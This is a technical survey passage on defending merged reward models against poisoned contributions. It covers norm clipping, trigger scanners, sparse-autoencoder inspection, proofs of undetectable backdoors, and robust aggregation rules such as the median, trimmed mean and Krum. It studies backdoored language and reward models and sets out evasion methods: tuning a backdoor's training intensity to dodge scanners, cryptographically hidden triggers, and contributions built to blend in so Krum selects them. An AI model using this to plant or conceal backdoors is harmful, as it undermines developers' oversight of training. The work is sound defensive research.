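The search requires a reinforcement-learning run for each contribution, and it also finds many faults in models that have not been poisoned. It succeeded more than 80% of the time against three top-ranked reward models, one of them with 340 billion parameters. These models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation and answers with random text in the middle. The search varies only the answers, so it cannot find a trigger that belongs in the prompt.

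### Comparing the weights

A developer can also compare the lengths and directions of the task vectors, using simple arithmetic and no test inputs. Comparing lengths catches the crudest way to cancel dilution, which is to submit an overlong task vector. The usual measure of how much two directions differ is cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles.

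Zhang and colleagues tested this check on the task vectors of language models, not reward models. They measured each vector's average distance from the others in the merge. The benign vectors averaged between 0.9625 and 0.9798. A malicious one, built to make the merged model answer harmful requests, averaged 0.9634, which is within the benign range. Clustering the vectors did no better. The separation between malicious and benign vectors scored 0.0215, where 1 means distinct groups and 0 means heavy overlap.

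All of these distances are close to 1 because the contributors trained their models for different skills. The honest vectors had almost no common direction from which the malicious one could deviate. This check could be more useful for reward models trained for the same purpose, since their task vectors may be more similar. However, an honest contributor with unusual labellers would also stand out.

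Developers can limit the length of a task vector without deciding whether it is malicious. Norm clipping shortens any vector longer than a chosen limit c and leaves its direction alone:

$$\tau_i \leftarrow \tau_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert \tau_i \rVert}\right)$$

Zhang and colleagues tried three limits against RogueMerge, and two treatments that involve further training. The utility ratio in the table is the backdoored merge's performance on ordinary tasks as a percentage of the base model's. The last column covers a separate attack that makes a model reveal its hidden instructions.

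| Defence | Backdoor success | Utility ratio | Success at revealing hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 132% | 78% |
| Loose clipping | 80% | 130% | 67.7% |
| Medium clipping | 40.5% | 123% | 68.3% |
| Tight clipping | 0% | 112% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 98.3% | 132% | 77.3% |
| Distillation | 59.8% | 130% | 74% |

They call the loss of utility from clipping prohibitive. That seems a little harsh for the medium limit, which gave a utility ratio of 123%, the same as a merge of clean models without clipping. But the backdoor still worked 40.5% of the time under the medium limit, and the tight limit that stopped it left the merge's utility ratio 11 points below that of the clean merge. Clipping was also much less effective against the attack in the last column. As with plain dilution, a zero success rate for an exact-string backdoor is a poor guide to how well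 clipping would work against a biased preference.

Fine-tuning the malicious model on clean data before the merge barely affected the backdoor. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, removed about two fifths of it. Both methods require a training run, and neither was nearly enough, even though the attack was not designed to resist them.

### Trigger scanners and false alarms

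A trigger scanner searches a model for inputs that sharply change its behaviour. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight language models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to make a model reproduce poisoned training examples it has memorised. It then looks for recurring strings in those examples and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and attention.

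The scanner detected 36 of 41 language models whose backdoors produce a fixed output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with a more varied backdoor that makes them write insecure code.

A reward model is harder to check than a language model because it outputs a number and cannot write out what it has memorised. A developer could try restoring the base model's text-output layer, but fine-tuning may have changed the network too much for that to work. The effects of poisoning on attention might still be measurable.

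*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports another scanning method, which finds phrases related to a trigger. In a Llama-2-7B model with a trigger about deployment, the method ranked phrases about deployment highest. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would at least give a developer a topic to probe.

*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) uses reward scores to check suspected triggers in five models poisoned through human feedback. The method slightly alters a suspected trigger and measures how much the reward changes. The reward changed less for real triggers than for other strings that also caused bad behaviour. This check can confirm a suspected trigger, but a different method has to find it first.

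Scanners would probably catch a prepared attacker less often than published detection rates suggest. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that training a backdoor either more or less intensively than usual made it significantly harder to detect. The scanners that Zhang and colleagues tried against RogueMerge also failed to find its backdoor.

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when poisoned contributions are rare. Suppose that a developer receives 100 contributions, two of them poisoned, and the scanner catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. On average it flags 1.8 poisoned models and 4.9 clean ones, or 6.7 in total, so the chance that a flagged model is poisoned is

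$$\frac{2 \times 0.90}{2 \times 0.90 + 98 \times 0.05} = \frac{1.8}{6.7} \approx 27\%$$

Nearly three in four accusations would be wrong. Rejecting every flagged model may still be worthwhile, since it discards about five honest contributions and reduces the poisoned share from 2% to 0.2%. But the developer shouldn't treat a flag as proof of poisoning, or tell a contributor that it is.

A second scanner with the same error rates would raise the 27% to about 87% for models that both scanners flag if their errors are independent, but two scanners that look for the same sign will probably make the same mistakes. If attackers adapt until the original scanner catches only 10% of poisoned models, 1.9% of the models that pass will be poisoned, so the scan will barely reduce the risk.

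### Looking inside with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent another model's internal activity as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. People can often work out what a feature means by reading the texts that activate it. If a planted preference depends on a recognisable feature, inspecting the features could reveal it even if nobody suspected it beforehand.

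Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, applied the idea to reward models built on Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They trained these models on about 102,000 preference pairs from safety datasets. Their autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once, and it learned from 100 million tokens of general text before moving on to the preference data. For each feature, they added up its activity over the preferred answers (h⁺) and over the rejected answers (h⁻), and calculated

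$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features and keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. A value of s far from zero means that the feature separates preferred answers from rejected ones. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the highest-ranking features were to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 of them. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as people more than 80% of the time.

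Feature descriptions still need careful reading. The top-ranked feature had a score of 0.59, and GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful or discriminatory material. By the formula, a positive score means that the feature was more active in the preferred answers, the opposite of what one would expect from the description. To find out whether a reward model gives higher scores for a feature, a developer has to change the feature and see how the model's score changes.

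Shi and colleagues tested their 32 features by using them to choose which labels to flip. Flipping a few labels on the pairs with the strongest safety signal substantially reduced the new reward model's accuracy on safety, with almost no effect on its accuracy on chat. Removing the pairs with the weakest signal improved accuracy on safety. The features clearly capture something the reward model uses, and they could help a developer clean a donated dataset. But the researchers knew what they were looking for and did not try to find a preference planted by someone else.

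A backdoor would be harder to find because its feature stays inactive until the trigger appears. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German after a fixed trigger. Autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. Some features that detected a trigger did not control the behaviour, so removing them would not have disabled the backdoor.

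Inspecting contributions with sparse autoencoders takes considerable work. Each contribution has different internal activity, so the developer would probably have to train or adapt an autoencoder for each one, then have people or a language model interpret the features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) suggests a way to reduce this work. It builds a pre-trained autoencoder into the reward model itself, so that each score traces back to a small number of features. If the developer supplied a fixed network and autoencoder, contributors would submit little more than a list of feature weights, which a reviewer could read. No one appears to have tested this as a defence against poisoning.

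### When detection is impossible

Better scanners can't solve the whole problem, because some backdoors are provably undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for classifiers in 2022.

The first assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. If they exist, a supplier can add to any classifier a backdoor that responds only to inputs with a valid digital signature, which no one can forge without the supplier's secret key. Without that key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ, so a tester cannot find the backdoor by probing the model.

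This theorem guarantees secrecy only against testers who query the classifier without examining its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the part of the network that checks signatures, so someone who studies the weights might notice it, even without being able to trigger it.

The second result covers testers who have all the weights and the training data. If h is an honestly trained classifier and h̃ is a backdoored one, every efficient test D satisfies

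$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

where ε is too small to be useful. The test therefore flags backdoored models hardly more often than clean ones. The proof applies only to two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random. It assumes that certain problems are hard to solve, including problems about lattices that also underlie modern encryption. The supplier runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a proof that the supplier followed the training procedure would not help unless it also covered those numbers.

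Neither theorem establishes whether a backdoor in a fine-tuned reward model can be detected. A reward model acts as a classifier when it compares two answers, so the first theorem plausibly extends to tests that only query it. But a contributor must keep the developer's architecture, and the developer can subtract the shared base model's weights and examine the difference. The second theorem doesn't apply, because a fine-tuned reward model has many layers and starts from known weights instead of random ones. Neither theorem covers averaging with other models, which might well break a mechanism as delicate as a signature check.

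A later paper, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), extends the theory to larger networks by assuming indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful form of program scrambling. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that this approach remains far from practical and that even honest models would need to contain scrambled circuits. Their own backdoors are undetectable even to a tester with unlimited computing power, but the network's first layer must be random and frozen. They also note that one of the 2022 constructions gives the backdoor's owner less power than an outsider could get without the key.

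The results closest to real pipelines are for image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in pre-trained networks, including vision transformers, with success rates above 93% on a standard image dataset. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has random noise added to its weights, so it doesn't rule out detection by a developer who treats the noise itself as suspicious. Accuracy also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the 2022 method to similar image networks and argues that nothing in principle limits the method to such networks. Similar attacks may soon work on reward models.

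An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that no one can see. Their simplest example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, pick a random number u and compute

$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big)$$

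The two u's cancel, so the correct result is still x + y, but P never receives the original sum. Each of the three calls is wrong 15% of the time, so the result is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, without anyone having to find out which inputs P gets wrong.

The method works because addition has a known structure. The paper proves similar results for cases where the correct labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a class that includes small decision trees. It also shows that some assumption about the correct labels is necessary. Human preferences have no such known structure, and there is no obvious way to replace one comparison of answers with several random comparisons whose results determine the original. A developer could average the reward over several rewordings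 of each prompt, which would weaken a backdoor that needs exact wording. Averaging would do little against a backdoor that responds to a topic or tone, and it would multiply the computation needed for scoring.

There is better news for developers who receive only labels. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who controls nothing else cannot plant a backdoor with a cryptographically hidden trigger rule. Suppose that training on a labelled sample S successfully installs the backdoor, and that B reports whether the backdoor fires on input x. Then

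$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\,x)$$

is itself a rule for recognising triggers. Anyone with an equally large labelled sample can run the same training and get an equally good rule. A trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn is therefore also too hard for an attacker to teach. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory. With an easy secret, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together, and with a hard one both stayed at chance.

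Kaneko's argument also covers poisoned preference pairs that pass through a reward model into a policy. Its large practical limit is that the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which developers rarely have before an attack. It also does not cover training texts an attacker has built around a secret key, or any contributor who sets the weights or the random numbers. If contributors agree, a developer is safer collecting preference labels on its own texts and training the reward model itself.

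## How the median, the trimmed mean and Krum work

Some poisoned contributions will pass every check, so a developer also needs a way to combine contributions that limits the harm from a few bad ones. The best-known robust aggregation rules come from federated learning, where some participants may send the server anything. Researchers call such participants Byzantine, after a 1982 paper about generals who cannot trust each other's messages.

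*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that no weighted average is robust, because a single malicious participant can make it equal any vector it chooses. If the other contributions are x₁ to xₙ₋₁ and the attacker wants the plain average to be u, it submits nu − (x₁ + … + xₙ₋₁). Adding honest contributors doesn't help, because the attacker can always submit a larger vector. Robust rules avoid this by ranking the contributions or measuring the distances between them.

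### The definitions

Let x₁ to xₙ be the contributions, each a list of d numbers. They can be task vectors, with d in the billions, or the scores that n reward models give to one answer, with d equal to 1. The developer assumes that at most f contributions are malicious.

The coordinate-wise median treats each position in the list separately. It sorts the n numbers in that position and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if n is even:

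$$[x_{\text{median}}]_j = \mathrm{median}\big([x_1]_j, \ldots, [x_n]_j\big)$$

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also works position by position. It drops the f largest and the f smallest numbers and averages the rest. If x₍ᵢ₎ⱼ is the i-th smallest number in position j, then

$$[x_{\text{trimmed}}]_j = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f} x_{(i)j}$$

The trimmed mean is the plain mean when f is zero, and the median when f is as large as possible and the number of contributors is odd.

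Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire, compares whole contributions and returns the one with the closest neighbours. For each contribution, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, a set called Nᵢ here, and picks the contribution with the smallest sum:

$$s(i) = \sum_{k \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_k \rVert^2, \qquad x_{\text{Krum}} = x_{i^*} \;\text{ with }\; i^* = \arg\min_i s(i)$$

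When Krum scores a contribution, it has to ignore the others that are farthest from it. If it added up the distances to all of them, some attackers could submit extreme vectors that move the overall average far from the honest contributions, and another could submit that average and be selected.

Multi-Krum averages the m contributions with the smallest sums. The developer chooses m; m = 1 gives Krum and m = n gives the plain average. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (Gillespie, 2026) sets m to n − f − 2. Blanchard and colleagues' original version, m-Krum, instead selects one contribution with Krum, removes it, and runs Krum again on the rest until it has selected m.

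| Rule | Contributors needed | What the developer must set | Work grows in proportion to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | n ≥ 2f + 1 | Nothing | dn |
| Trimmed mean | n ≥ 2f + 1 | f | dn log n |
| Krum | n ≥ 2f + 3 | f | dn² |
| Multi-Krum, sums calculated once | n ≥ 2f + 3 | f and m | dn² |
| m-Krum, repeated selection | n ≥ 2f + 3 + m | f and m | dn², up to m times |

Krum's condition limits how much malicious contributions can help each other get selected. Each one has at most f − 1 others to support it, so if n is 2f + 3, at least two of its f + 1 nearest neighbours must be honest. Being close to copies of itself is therefore not enough for a malicious contribution to be selected.

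*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives how much computation the median, the trimmed mean and both single-pass Krum rules need. None of these rules needs enough to be a serious obstacle for merging reward models. With ten contributors, Krum compares 45 pairs of weight lists once, without training anything or scoring any answers.

### Seven contributors, two of them malicious

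Suppose seven reward models each score two answers, and the first answer scores higher by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 5 and 5 points. The two 5s come from malicious models. The mean of the five honest margins is 1.02, but the mean of all seven is 2.16.

The median is the fourth number, 1.1. The trimmed mean drops 0.7, 0.9 and both 5s, and averages the other three to get 1.17. Krum uses 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 neighbours for each number:

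| Value | Three nearest neighbours | Squared distances | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.4 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 1.4 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 (each) | 5, 1.4, 1.1 | 0 + 12.96 + 15.21 | 28.17 |

Krum picks 0.9. If the attackers submit 5,000 instead of 5, the plain mean rises to about 1,429, but the results of the three robust rules don't change.

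Multi-Krum with m equal to 3 averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and gets 1.0. The version with repeated selection fails on the same numbers. It picks 0.9 first, then either 1.0 or 1.1, which tie. Five numbers are then left, so each is scored on its distance to only one neighbour, and the method picks a 5 because its distance to the other 5 is zero. The average of the three picked numbers is about 2.3, which is worse than the plain mean. The condition in the table rules this case out, since it requires ten contributors when f is 2 and m is 3.

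Selection rules also have two practical drawbacks. Gillespie proves that when two contributions have equal sums, an arbitrarily small change can switch which one multi-Krum selects, and the result then jumps by their difference divided by m. Rounding differences between two computers could therefore produce different merged models from the same contributions. The developer also can't update an earlier selection when a new contributor arrives, and has to keep every original model and run the rule again on all of them.

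### What the guarantees promise

The breakdown point of a rule is the share of contributions an attacker must control to push the result arbitrarily far. For the plain mean of n contributions, one is enough, so the breakdown point is 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows. For the median, it is one half. A trimmed mean set to tolerate f bad contributions withstands that many, but f + 1 can push its result arbitrarily far.

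*Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) gives a short proof that the median stays within the range of the honest numbers, whatever the bad ones are, if fewer than half the numbers are bad. If q of n numbers are bad, the median's position in the sorted list is somewhere from q + 1 to n − q. Counting the median itself, at least q + 1 numbers are no larger than it, and at least q + 1 are no smaller. Only q numbers are bad, so at least one honest number is no larger than the median and at least one is no smaller.

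Jiang checked this on robot controllers that combine several predictions of the same movement. In 53,704 time steps where some but fewer than half of the predictions were bad, the median always stayed within the range of the clean ones, while the mean fell outside it 81% to 93% of the time. When exactly half the predictions were bad, the median fell outside the range 71% to 84% of the time, because one of the two middle numbers was then bad. An even split like this can't happen with an odd number of contributors.

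In the example with seven models, two attackers can move the median only between 0.9 and 1.1, and the trimmed mean between 0.87 and 1.17. But a number within the honest range can still have the wrong sign, and *Fall of Empires* (2019) exploits this weakness.

A finer measure is (f, κ)-robustness, which Allouah and colleagues introduced. It compares a rule's error with how much the honest contributions differ from each other. A rule F has this property if, for every set S of n − f contributions with average x̄_S,

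$$\lVert F(x_1,\ldots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S\rVert^2$$

The inequality has to hold for every such set because any of them could be the honest one. On the right, κ multiplies the variance of the contributions in S. A small κ keeps the result close to the honest average. If the honest contributions are identical, the rule must return exactly their shared value.

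In the example, the honest variance is 0.0536. The table shows each rule's squared error divided by this variance, next to the κ that Allouah and colleagues prove.

| Rule | Result | Squared error ÷ honest variance | Proven κ for n = 7, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.16 | 24.1 | None |
| Median | 1.1 | 0.12 | 11.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.17 | 0.40 | 6.7 |
| Krum | 0.9 | 0.27 | 10.0 |

The κ for Krum applies to a variant that counts one more neighbour, needs only n ≥ 2f + 1, and picks 1.0 here. The proven limits are loose, so they are more useful for showing that the damage is bounded than for ranking the rules on a small group.

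No rule can achieve a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.67 with two malicious contributors out of seven. Suppose that five contributors submit 0 and two submit 1. The five who submitted 0 could all be honest, so the rule must return 0. But if the two 1s are honest and two of the 0s are malicious, the honest average is 0.4 and the honest variance is 0.24. The squared error is then 0.16, and κ must be at least 0.16/0.24 = 0.67. Every robust rule therefore risks ignoring an honest minority. With three malicious contributors out of seven, the minimum κ rises to 3.

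### Choosing f

A developer rarely knows how many contributors are malicious. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) proves that underestimating this number can lead to unlimited error. If the developer in the example sets f to 1, the trimmed mean drops only one of the 5s and returns 1.88. If the 5s were 5,000s, it would return about 1,001.

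Guessing too high is safer but has a cost. If the developer prepares for g malicious contributors and there are really f, the smallest possible κ is

$$\frac{g}{n-f-g}$$

With ten contributors and one attacker, preparing for one attacker gives a κ of 0.125, and preparing for four gives 0.8. Even if nobody is malicious, the trimmed mean and the median have a higher, and therefore worse, κ than the plain mean. With seven honest contributors, κ is 0 for the plain mean, 0.4 for a trimmed mean with f set to 2, and 0.75 for the median.

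The number f counts contributions, not people. Someone who registers three accounts can supply three malicious contributions. Contributors with the same owner or training data may fail together, so it is reasonable to treat them as a block.

### Evidence from federated learning

In an ordinary setting, bad contributions can cause only a small loss of accuracy under the median or the trimmed mean. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 40 machines, two of which had wrong labels. With a plain mean, accuracy was 88.0% without bad machines and 76.8% with the two bad ones. With the same two bad machines, accuracy was 87.2% under the median and 86.9% under the trimmed mean. The bad machines sent moderate values, so a check for extreme contributions could have missed them.

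The problem is harder when honest contributors differ a lot. For this case, Allouah and colleagues propose an extra step called nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each contribution with the average of its n − f nearest contributions, including itself, before the rule is applied. In the example, each honest number becomes 1.02 and each 5 becomes 2.7, so the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return exactly the honest mean.

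The proof behind mixing is less useful for small groups. It guarantees only that κ after mixing is at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f), where the κ in the formula is the value before mixing. With 100 contributors, five of them malicious, the limit for the median falls from 4.5 to 2.3, but with seven contributors, two of them malicious, it rises from 11 to 39. The case for mixing in small groups therefore depends on experiments. On digit classifiers with four attackers among 17 participants, mixing raised the median's worst accuracy across five attacks from 19.5% to 75.2%.

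These results don't transfer directly to reward models. In federated learning, later training steps can correct earlier errors, but a developer usually merges reward models only once.

### Applying a rule to weights

Applying one of these rules to the contributors' weights produces a single model that takes as little compute to run as any other merged model. But taking the median of each weight separately can combine values that no contributor used together, and the resulting network may not work.

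Suppose three honest contributors supply the last layers (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and an answer has the features (1, 1, 1). All three models give the answer a score of 1. The coordinate-wise median of the layers is (0, 0, 0), so the merged model gives it a score of 0, which is outside the range of the honest models' scores. A plain average of the layers would give 1. More generally, if each contributor changes different weights, the median discards all their changes and returns the base model.

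Yin and colleagues analysed something close to this kind of merge, in which each participant trains a model to completion and the server takes the median of the models once. They proved a guarantee only for convex quadratic losses, which neural networks don't have. The proof also requires more contributors than a typical merge would include. With 8 billion weights per model and 10,000 training records per contributor, it requires over 70 contributors even if none of them is malicious.

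Because a model has so many weights, a small error in each can also add up to a large error overall. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that, under a common assumption about the variance, the worst-case error of coordinate-wise rules is √d times the best achievable, where d is the number of weights. For 8 billion weights, √d is about 89,000. The κ in the earlier table doesn't depend on d, but it multiplies a variance summed over all the weights, so the total error can still grow with the size of the model.

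Krum returns one contributor's model unchanged, so it avoids the problem of mixed weights. But it also loses the benefits of averaging, and the model it returns may be a malicious one that was close to the others. Multi-Krum takes a plain average of whole models, which works if they share a base and haven't moved too far from it.

Krum's original proof also requires the honest contributions to be very similar. For seven contributors, two of them attackers, the typical distance of an honest vector from the honest average must be less than about a seventh of that average's length. This corresponds to an average cosine similarity above 0.98. Zhang and colleagues measured similarities of only 0.02 to 0.04 between honest task vectors for specialised language models. Reward models trained for the same purpose may be more alike, but someone would have to measure this before relying on the proof.

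### Applying a rule to scores

The guarantee is much more useful when the developer keeps the reward models separate and takes the median of their scores. The developer then combines only n numbers for each answer, and Jiang's proof applies to each answer separately, even when the input contains a trigger. The honest models don't have the backdoor, so they score the answer as usual, and the median stays within the range of their scores. The developer doesn't have to know what the trigger is or which models are malicious.

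The median gives only partial protection. If the honest scores for an answer follow a normal distribution, two attackers among seven models can raise the median by about half of the honest standard deviation on average. The policy may learn to exploit even this shift, but the limit doesn't depend on the size of the planted bonus. A plain mean would add two sevenths of the bonus to the score, however large the bonus was.

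The developer needs to shift the models' scores to a common zero point before taking the median. Suppose that three honest models give answers A and B the scores (1, 0), (3, 2) and (5, 4), and two malicious models each give them (−10, 10). The median is 1 for A and 4 for B, so B wins, although every honest model prefers A by one point. If the developer first subtracts each model's average score for the two answers, the medians become 0.5 and −0.5, and A wins.

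A median of scores also protects against accidents. *RoPoLL* (2026), which tests robust rules on panels of language models that act as judges, includes a case where a judge's scores are all zero because software couldn't read its reply. This affects a mean in the same way as a hostile contributor who scores every answer zero.

The ensemble described earlier, in which several last layers share one network, saves storage as well as compute. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten separate reward models based on Gemma-2B take up about 90 GB, while the shared version takes up 9.34 GB. Its ten last layers have 2,048 trainable weights each, or 20,480 in total.

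This design works better with untrusted contributors if the developer supplies the shared network and keeps it fixed. Each contributor then controls only 2,048 numbers and cannot train the network to recognise a new trigger. The developer can take the median of the ten scores with almost no extra computation. But contributors can express only preferences that depend on features the network already has.

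### Contributors who exaggerate their preferences

A contributor may sincerely prefer one kind of answer and exaggerate that preference to gain more influence. In the earlier example, suppose only the five honest models take part, and the contributor whose model gives 1.4 reports 5 instead. The mean rises from 1.02 to 1.74, but the median stays at 1.0. This contributor can move the median only by reporting less than 1.0, which would lower it when the contributor wants it higher.

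*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to people who supply preference labels. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences.

Methods that maximise the average reward are not strategyproof. Suppose each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of two features. The first labeller cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and the second cares only about the second, with weights (0, 1). Answer A has the features (0.5, 0.5) and answer B has (0.75, 0). If both labellers are honest, A wins with a total reward of 1, against 0.75 for B.

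Suppose the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature and reports (1, −1). The reported weights add up to (1, 0), so B wins with 0.75 to A's 0.5. The first labeller's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeller can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

Their alternative is the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate. The method has four steps:

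1. Estimate each labeller's reward weights from its labels.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the labeller was reporting.
3. Find every coordinate-wise median that can result from taking one point in each region.
4. Choose the policy with the highest reward under the least favourable of these medians.

Let s be the number of comparisons from each labeller and d the number of features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem says that with high probability, labeller i can gain at most

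$$c_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{s}}$$

by misreporting, whatever the other labellers do. The factor cᵢ is small when the labeller's comparisons cover the full range of possible policies. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit, provided that the coverage stays the same.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The true reward must be a weighted sum of known features, which is also what a last layer on a fixed network computes. The comparisons must cover every policy that a false report could produce, not just the best one. The policies must also be able to set each feature independently within fixed limits, which rules out trade-offs like the one between A and B, where getting more of the first feature means losing the second. Language model answers have many such trade-offs, for example between being thorough and being brief.

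If features are not assumed to be independent, any exactly strategyproof method with n labellers achieves at most 1/n of the best possible average reward in the worst case. This follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, which implies that such a method must either always obey the same labeller or always choose between the same two outcomes.

With the assumption, the policy's shortfall from the best average reward is at most, again without constants and logarithms,

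$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} + c^{*}\, n\sqrt{\frac{d}{s}}$$

where c* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term comes from using a median instead of a mean, and the second from estimating the weights. For ten labellers and 2,048 features, the first term is about 14. If c* is 1, the second drops below 1 only when each labeller supplies more than 200,000 comparisons. The guarantee is therefore better suited to many labellers and a few features than to a handful of large reward models.

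The theorem also doesn't cover the contributors who worry a developer most. It limits what one labeller can gain by misreporting, but not what several can gain by coordinating their reports. It assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons and fits the weights, so it doesn't apply to a contributor who supplies a finished model. It also doesn't limit the harm a labeller can do to everyone else, which matters if the contributor's aim is sabotage.

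### A short guide to choosing

Which rules can be used depends on the number of contributors. With only one or two, a single malicious contributor leaves no honest majority. The median can withstand one attacker among three contributors, two among five and three among seven. Krum's original guarantee covers one fewer attacker in each case.

| Situation | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| The developer can run every model, and f is unknown or close to half of n | Median of the normalised scores |
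| The developer can run every model, and f is known to be well below half of n | Trimmed mean of the normalised scores, with f set slightly high |
| The developer can run only one network, and contributors accept a fixed one | Separate last layers, then the median of their scores |
| The developer can run only one network, must accept full weights, and has at least 2f + 3 contributors | Multi-Krum with the sums calculated once, compared with a plain average on the developer's own test pairs |
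| The same, with fewer contributors | No merge; train a reward model on the contributors' data, or use one trusted model |

The trimmed mean makes better use of a large group than the median does. With 20 contributors and f set to 2, it averages 16 scores for each answer, while the median averages only the middle two. If the honest models' errors are independent and normally distributed, a large group needs about 57% more models for its median to be as precise as a plain mean. The median is worth the extra models when the developer has no good reason to think that f is small.

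## Where robust aggregation rules fail for reward models

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum protect a developer only when bad contributions lie far from the honest ones, honest contributions resemble each other, and malicious contributors are a known minority. But careful attackers can stay close to the honest contributions, and honest contributors can differ widely even with no attacker present. Most of the evidence on these rules comes from training over many rounds, whereas a developer usually merges reward models once.

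### Attackers who blend in

In the earlier example, five honest reward models preferred an answer by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 points, and two malicious ones reported 5. Suppose that the attackers report 1.3 instead. Krum still compares each number with its three nearest neighbours:

| Value | Three nearest neighbours | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.09 |
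| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.3 | 0.09 |
| 1.3 (each) | 1.3, 1.4, 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 1.4 | 1.3, 1.3, 1.1 | 0.11 |

Krum now picks 1.3, a value an attacker submitted. The median stays at 1.1 and the trimmed mean is 1.13, but the plain mean of all seven values is also 1.1, so none of the robust rules improves on it here.

The harm is small for a single score, because 1.3 is only 0.28 above the honest mean. It is much larger if the contributions are whole models, because the attacker's model, including any backdoor, becomes the merged reward model.

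Blending in is easier with billions of weights than with one number. Suppose that each of d weights varies independently between honest models, with standard deviation σ. The squared distance between two honest models is then about 2dσ². If a malicious model differs from the honest average by zσ in every weight, its squared distance from each honest model is about

$$(1 + z^2)\,d\sigma^2$$

When z is below 1, this is less than 2dσ², so the malicious model is closer to every honest model than the honest models are to each other. Krum therefore selects it over them.

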